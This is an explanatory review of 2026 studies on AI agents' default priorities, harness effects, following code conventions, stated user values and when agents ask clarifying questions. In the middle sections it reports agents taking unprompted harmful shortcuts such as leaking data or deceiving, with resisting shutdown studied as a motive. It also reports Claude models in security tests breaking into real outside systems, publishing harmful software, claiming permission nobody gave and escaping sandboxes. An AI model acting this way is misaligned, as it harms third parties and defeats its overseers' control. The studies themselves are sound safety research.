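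Part of the difference may come from the harness, the software that runs a model as an agent by giving it tools and passing back the results. Dong and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 in four harnesses and found that the models' values shifted with the harness, sometimes in opposite directions. In OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.4 became less closed-minded by their measure, while Kimi K2.5 became more closed-minded. In the OpenClaw harness, conformity rose from seventh to second on one list of Claude Sonnet 4.6's priorities. These tendencies therefore depend on both the model and the harness, so a user who switches apps may get an agent with different priorities even if the model is the same.

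They conclude that changing the harness can matter as much as changing to a model from another family. But the comparison is uneven, because they measured the harness's effect on individual values and compared the models by their average scores across whole lists of values, which vary less. Each value also appears in only about 26 tasks on average, so some of the smaller shifts may be noise.

Averaging also affects the other main finding, that the 14 models have broadly similar values. Every model's average score across a list of moral values was between 5.9 and 6.3. But each task sets two values against each other, so a model that scores high on one tends to score low on the other, and its average stays near the middle. Scores for single values differ far more. For respecting authority, Grok 4.20 scored 7.8 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.1.

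The models' rankings are better evidence of similarity. On the moral list, care or loyalty came first for 11 of the 14 models. On a list of life values, family loyalty was in the top two for ten models, and privacy was in the bottom two for all 14. The low ranking for privacy doesn't contradict the earlier result about batteries, because psychologists designed the life-values list for people, and privacy there means having time to oneself. That raises the question of what some of these scores mean for an agent.

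Of these experiments, Agent-ValueBench comes closest to measuring values, because its tasks force a choice between two things that people care about. The difference between Grok and Gemini on authority is too large for convention to explain and is unlikely to be due to chance. But because Dong and colleagues designed every task to contain a conflict, their results don't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary errands.

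### Harmful shortcuts that nobody asked for

An agent's priorities matter most when one of its options would harm someone. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents choose such an option when nobody has asked them to. They call this "intrinsic value misalignment". A case counts only if a properly working agent violates human ethical norms even though a safe option is available, and the situation contains no malicious request, misleading information or unsafe tool.

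In one of their examples, an AI system summarizes patients' records at an overwhelmed hospital, and a doctor urgently wants the next summary. The system can carry on as usual or send the records to an outside service that would process them faster. Nobody has told it to keep the records inside the hospital, but a human assistant wouldn't need to be told.

Chen and colleagues combined five possible motives, such as saving effort or resisting shutdown, with five kinds of harm, such as deception or violating privacy. An AI system wrote 100 situations for each combination, and 1,396 of the 2,500 passed the researchers' quality checks. They ran 21 models through these situations and had GPT-4o judge the results. People who checked 60 of the runs agreed with GPT-4o 95 percent of the time about whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

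On average, the agents took the harmful action in 20.9 percent of cases. The rate ranged from 10.7 percent for Claude 4.5 to 25.6 percent for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model. An even smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B, had a lower rate than most, probably because it often failed to do anything useful.

How often agents did harm depended more on the kind of harm than on the model. Agents disclosed sensitive data in 41.5 percent of the situations that tempted them to, and deceived someone in 37 percent, but they resorted to blackmail in only 0.3 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers' policies and training data clearly condemn blackmail, while the rules about sharing data are vaguer and the harm is less immediate. Saving effort was the most common motive for doing harm, so when the rules were vague, agents often chose whatever was quickest.

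Chen and colleagues read 20 of the harmful runs to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the agent recognized the competing considerations but put something like speed or convenience ahead of safety. That priority is a value in the same sense as the shopping agents' weights, though few users would endorse it. In two runs the agent misunderstood what it had permission to do, which is poor judgment. In the other two it kept choosing a risky tool that the task didn't need, which seems more like a quirk. Twenty runs are too few to estimate proportions, but they show that the label "value misalignment" covers several different failures.

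Randomness doesn't seem to explain the overall rate of harmful actions. When Chen and colleagues varied two settings that control the randomness of GPT-4.1's output, the rate stayed between 18.5 and 20.5 percent. But this doesn't show that GPT-4.1 would do the same thing twice in the same hospital, because different situations could have gone wrong each time.

GPT-4.1 also took harmful actions more often than it approved of them. When Chen and colleagues described the harmful action and asked whether it was ethical, the model approved in 3.25 percent of cases. Asked to choose between the harmful action and the safe one, it chose the harmful one 13.5 percent of the time. In the full situation, with tools and a colleague in a hurry, it took the harmful action 20 percent of the time. Like the results from Agent-ValueBench, this suggests that a model's answers don't reliably predict its behavior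 as an agent.

Chen and colleagues wrote the situations to be tempting, so the average of 20.9 percent does not estimate how often agents do harm in everyday use. Some of the norms are also debatable. Hospitals send records to outside companies under contract, and an agent might reasonably assume that a service among its tools is approved.

### Test exercises that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's system, which was hard or impossible to do by the intended route. The user told the model that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test, so it did. The user didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to touch.

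The incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model. Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a real company's database. Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, then copied and altered the real company's users' data. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the test had no working way to stop, so the model carried on and broke into a third party's system.

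In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic treated the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures. The models seemed to have attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of a simulation. If that were the full explanation, the models would resemble Christiano's assistant, who bought apples because he was wrong about what his boss liked. In the September assessment, Anthropic revised this account and identified two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task.

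The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized that the systems were real in about 1 percent of its steps. Anthropic also added signs that the internet was real and reran the moment when the model committed to publishing the software. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It dropped the plan only when told unambiguously that the system was live.

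Christiano's assistant would have chosen differently with better information, but Mythos 5 changed its choice only when it was nearly certain that its target was real. In terms of the error argument, a model that continues after admitting that its target may be real acts as if harming a stranger's business matters much less than finishing an exercise. The testers surely didn't want that weighting, and it contradicts the character Anthropic has tried to give Claude. Anthropic looked for a cause in the model's training but didn't find a definite one.

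Opus 4.7 seems to have been careless in a different way. When Anthropic questioned it partway through, it usually answered that the company was real but it had permission to access the system. When asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that nobody had. In reruns without any new information, it engaged with the company's system about 69 percent of the time. This rate fell to about 23 percent when the system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator forbade it. The model's behavior depended on what it thought its principal allowed, but it failed to check, so this was mainly poor judgment.

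Chance also affected what the models did. The research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the same moment, it continued in most runs, so the original stop is weak evidence of good values. Recent activity also had a strong effect. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 percent of runs when Anthropic had just reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", and a person with a settled respect for other people's property wouldn't show it.

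Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out an attack. Anthropic also found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercises or tried to hide what they had done. METR, which evaluates AI models, is investigating independently. Some cases involved a mistake about internet access, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute has reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online in a test where the institute had deliberately given it access.

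To test whether other models would behave the same way, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could complete only by going beyond the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving someone, in 82 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. These rates are probably too high, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behavior. The newer models also did harm only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated.

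The differences between models are more informative than the rates. Anthropic tested eight of its own models in the exercise, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 12 percent. In coding tasks unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its restricted workspace in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic built all of these models, so a user who stays with the same developer may still get a very different agent after an update.

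## Whether context, instructions and questions replace the agent's defaults

An agent's default affects the outcome only when nothing replaces it. A tendency to book cheap restaurants has little effect on what a team eats if the agent drops it as soon as it reads about last month's dinner or the manager mentions a vegan colleague. An agent can learn what to do instead from the records it works with, from the user's instructions or by asking.

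### Following existing code

Programming is a good setting for testing the effect of context, because a coding agent usually adds to code that other people wrote. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small task-management program and asked them to add a feature that looks up a task and returns its details. The instructions left some choices open, such as whether to return the task's ID as a number or as text, and either version passed the same tests. The experiments covered six such choices in 5,625 trials, using two Claude models and two OpenAI models.

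In the first stage, the program contained no similar features to copy. All four agents had the same default for each of the six choices, and they followed it in 359 of 360 runs. Switching agents therefore wouldn't have revealed these defaults, just as it wouldn't have with the battery that all six models bought from the private retailer. A default that every agent shares isn't necessarily neutral. These defaults were fairly harmless, since each was the most direct way to write the code. For example, the agents returned the ID as a number because the database stored it as one.

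Zhu and colleagues then put six similar features back into the program, all written the opposite way from the default. The agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs, so a default that had been nearly universal almost disappeared. The change can't be attributed to context alone, because the agents were also instructed at this stage to follow the conventions of the existing code.

Existing code is often inconsistent, so the experiment also included mixtures of the two versions. Three of the six existing features dealt with tasks, like the new one, and three dealt with projects. When all the project files used one version, the agents chose the other in 21 percent of runs if one task file used it, 49 percent if two did and 96 percent if all three did. When only project files used a version, the agents chose it in just 13 of 360 runs, even if all three project files used it.

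The number of examples sometimes mattered less than which file they were in. In 11 of 15 runs of one test on naming a data field, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied a single example from the file that lists tasks, but it never copied two examples in the other task files. Agents with identical defaults also responded differently to the same mixture of examples. When one task file returned IDs as text, Sonnet did the same in 10 of 15 runs and GPT-6 Sol in 1.

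A manager's records can be just as mixed. If two of the team's last three dinners were at cheap restaurants and the third was at one with a good vegan menu, an agent has to decide which is the best guide to the next. Even consistent records rarely show why people made their choices. The team may have gone to cheap restaurants all last year because the vegan colleague hadn't joined yet. If so, an agent that follows precedent has replaced its own default with an outdated one.

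A written rule worked better than a code example. Zhu and colleagues made all six features favor a version other than the one they wanted. The agents never produced working code in the desired version in 60 runs without guidance. They did so in 38 runs when given a code example, and in 59 when given a written rule that took priority over existing code. The researchers also tested a rule in four open-source projects, where it raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120. But these rules described exactly what the code should look like, and few people give such exact instructions about a dinner.

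### Stating values to a web agent

People are more likely to tell an agent roughly what they care about. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 14 tasks, such as buying milk or picking a restaurant, using copies of six websites, including Amazon, Yelp and Airbnb. Some instructions gave only the task. Others also described a user with a broad value, such as frugality or tradition, or a more concrete preference, such as vegan food or luxury. The researchers used 12 such descriptions and analyzed 427 completed runs. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator, which are now old.

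When the instructions gave only the task, the agents tended to choose cheaper products. On average, they chose headphones at the 9th percentile of price, milk at the 28th and shoes at the 42nd. When they couldn't decide by price, they often relied on ratings and bestseller badges. There were only 55 of these runs, about one for each combination of agent and task, so each percentile is based on only a few purchases.

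The agents acted differently when users stated a value. They chose organic products for a user who cared about people and nature, and looked for family-owned businesses for one who valued tradition. They also used more filters and compared more options. But the agents still had to interpret the value. Concern for nature might lead someone to buy organic milk or shoes that last longer, and some agents treated a durable brand as a sign of this value. One agent, looking for a café for a vegan user, reasoned that a review containing the word "vegetarian" might mean the café had vegan food, though a manager would probably want the agent to check the menu.

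Agents also failed to act on values they had understood. Some planned to look for a long-established café, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. When the user was frugal, agents consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even though comparable pairs without a badge cost less. The user's stated value matched the agents' default in the headphone example, so poor judgment seems a more likely cause of the mistake than a competing value.

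Badges also shortened the search. Among runs with a stated value, GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps when the site showed promotional badges and 5.9 when it didn't. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so differences between tasks may explain part of this gap, although Gebreegziabher and colleagues still found an effect when they controlled for the type of task. The agent therefore responds to what the website emphasizes as well as to the user's instructions.

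The coding agents were newer and had easier rules to follow, so the two experiments don't show why one kind of instruction worked better. Still, it makes sense that an exact instruction overrides a default more reliably than a broad one. But users can give exact instructions only about choices they have foreseen.

### What agents gain by asking

By asking questions, an agent can sometimes make up for what the user forgot to specify. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from three existing benchmarks covering office work, software repair and the use of online tools. They deleted details such as which file to use or what counts as a "top" customer, then ran agents on the results to see how much the missing details mattered. This produced 285 underspecified tasks. They then let agents question a simulated user, another language model that knew the missing details and answered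 questions only about those.

The table shows how often three of the agents asked, and how often they succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Agent | Asked, online tools | Success without and with asking | Asked, software repair | Success without and with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% of trials | 42% → 74% | 81% of trials | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
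| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

Questions clearly helped with the online tools. But the agents differed greatly in how readily they asked them, which is itself a default. Gemini 3 Flash never asked any about software repair, so its user would have had no chance to correct its guesses. GPT-5.2, by contrast, asked unnecessary questions in 38 percent of the trials in which it asked anything.

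Vague wording could cause more trouble than leaving a detail out. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase like "the file", agents often made a confident but wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail sometimes made the gap easier to notice. People use vague phrases like "near the office" all the time.

The benchmark may overstate how useful questions are for a choice like the one between the two restaurants. Every deleted detail had a correct answer that the simulated user knew, and Pu and colleagues excluded requests with several valid interpretations. A real manager may have no view about the $120 until the agent asks, and may need to think about it.

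### When an answer comes too late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested how much the timing of an answer matters. They took 84 of the underspecified tasks and supplied the missing detail at a set point, without waiting for the agent to ask. They chose each point as a percentage of the number of actions the agent usually needed when it had full instructions. The experiment took more than 6,000 runs. On the tasks with online tools, the agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts at these rates:

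| When the agent got the missing detail | Detail about the goal | Detail about which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A detail about the goal lost most of its value within the first third of the task, probably because almost everything the agent does depends on the goal. These figures come from only 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for data. The pattern also didn't hold in software repair, where agents that learned the goal 90 percent of the way through succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for agents that never learned it.

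By default, agents tended to ask questions late. In 300 sessions of office work, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of its sessions, and its first question came 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent of its sessions, typically halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

But an agent can't always ask at the start. The manager's preference between cost and inclusion is part of the goal, but the agent doesn't know that it matters until a search turns up two restaurants that differ on both. If the agent tried to settle everything beforehand, it would have to ask about many conflicts that never arise. The best time to ask is after the search and before the deposit, and the agent will do so only if it recognizes the trade-off.

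### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Simulated users don't get annoyed, so data from real users is useful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes data from 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 percent) and to get approval for an action (11 percent).

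New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

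The data show that an agent in everyday use asks questions, and asks more when a task is harder, but not whether it asks about the right things. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To find the questions it should have asked but didn't, someone would need a record of the choices it made without asking.

### How many questions it takes to avoid a catastrophe

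Missing a question about dinner is forgivable, but some mistakes can't be undone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved how the need to ask depends on what an agent can learn from the answers. In each round of their model, an agent faces a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. If μₜ is the chance of getting through round t safely, the chance of getting through all T rounds is

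μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's chance of avoiding it. A regret of 0 means the agent is as safe as the mentor, while a regret close to 1 means the mentor is almost certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one.

The agent never observes these chances, so it has to assume that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. More precisely, it assumes that using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of safety by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

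The first result is that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls toward zero as T grows, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with one safe action and one slightly dangerous one, and the right answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose the situations are numbers between 0 and 1, with L equal to 1 and 1,000 equal sections. An agent faces 100,000 situations and asks 100 times. It gets no answer for at least 900 sections, so it has to guess in those and is wrong about 45,000 times. Each wrong guess has a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on average, so the chance of surviving all of them is less than 1 in 50,000.

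The second, more encouraging result is that the agent can bring both its regret and its rate of asking toward zero if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent mostly follows rules that have matched the mentor's past answers. It asks occasionally at random, and also whenever a situation is too different from any in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. Gulati and colleagues cite only the warning, which makes the need for constant questions sound more general than it is.

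Both results assume that the mentor has a fixed policy, which the smoker who says yes to cigarettes on Friday and no on Monday may not have. The agent also inherits the mentor's blind spots, since its regret is measured only against the mentor. If the manager would have forgotten the vegan colleague and booked the cheaper restaurant, an agent that does the same has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues were concerned with catastrophes, where it makes sense to require a mentor who is almost always safe, but a manager is less reliable at judging whether everyone will have a good dinner.

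### Choices that users don't notice

Users can override only the choices they notice, so it matters how many they leave to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made roughly 70 percent of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each request set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the decisions into planning and execution and judged who had made each one.

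Most execution decisions are probably like the choice of route for a phone call, but some matter to the user later. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to add a login system. The agent may install a library, a package of code that someone else maintains, without mentioning it in its reply. The library comes with license terms and possible security flaws, and the developer may not discover it until an audit. The paper also cites a survey in which Edwin Ong and Alex Vikati sent 2,430 requests to three versions of Claude Code. After one update, the agent switched from recommending a database library called Prisma to recommending its rival, Drizzle. A developer who never looked at the list of libraries would have missed the change.

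An agent could list its choices at the end of each task. Lulla and Zhang have registered an experiment to test whether coding agents name every library they add when told to do so, but it has no results yet. A list of libraries is short enough to read, but listing every choice in a hundred actions would be too long, so someone has to select the choices that deserve the user's attention. In practice, the agent usually does this. Anthropic says in a footnote that stopping to ask a question "is itself a form of agency". An agent that asks the manager about the time of the dinner but not about the menus has already treated the menus as less important, and the manager sees only the question about the time.

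### Letting users set the threshold

Users can take back some of this control by telling the agent when to ask. Pu and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They added a note about the user to its instructions and ran 300 trials with each version.

| What the note told the agent | Questions asked | Gain in average score from asking |
|---|---|---|
| The user is waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |
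| The user is working on other things but is available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| The user is very busy and shouldn't be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent responded to the notes, asking the busy user less than half as many questions as the waiting one. It also asked more often when the missing detail was essential. The results show users roughly how much the extra questions help. With no note, the agent asked 62 more questions than it asked the busy user and gained 6.6 points. It asked the waiting user another 80 questions but gained only 2.3 more points.

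This is a good but incomplete reply to the worry that the agent controls the questions. Under the note about the busy user, the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual mistake. Booking the cheaper restaurant isn't a factual mistake, so an agent that followed the note perfectly would never ask about the vegan colleague. Even if a user could state exactly how disruptive an interruption is, two agents with different priors about the user might disagree about when a question is worth asking.

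A more concrete rule leaves less to the agent's judgment. The manager could require the agent to ask before making any nonrefundable payment, and the company's payment system could enforce the rule whatever the agent decided. But only the restaurant with the vegan menu requires a deposit, so the agent could still book the cheaper one without asking. The rule would protect the company's $100, but it would also make it easier for the agent to ignore the colleague.

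The manager could instead write, "Ask me whenever saving money would leave someone on the team worse off." This rule would cover the vegan colleague even if the manager had forgotten her, because it applies to a kind of trade-off rather than a particular case. The agent would still have to notice that a side dish is a poor dinner, but the manager would have decided that such a trade-off is worth an interruption.
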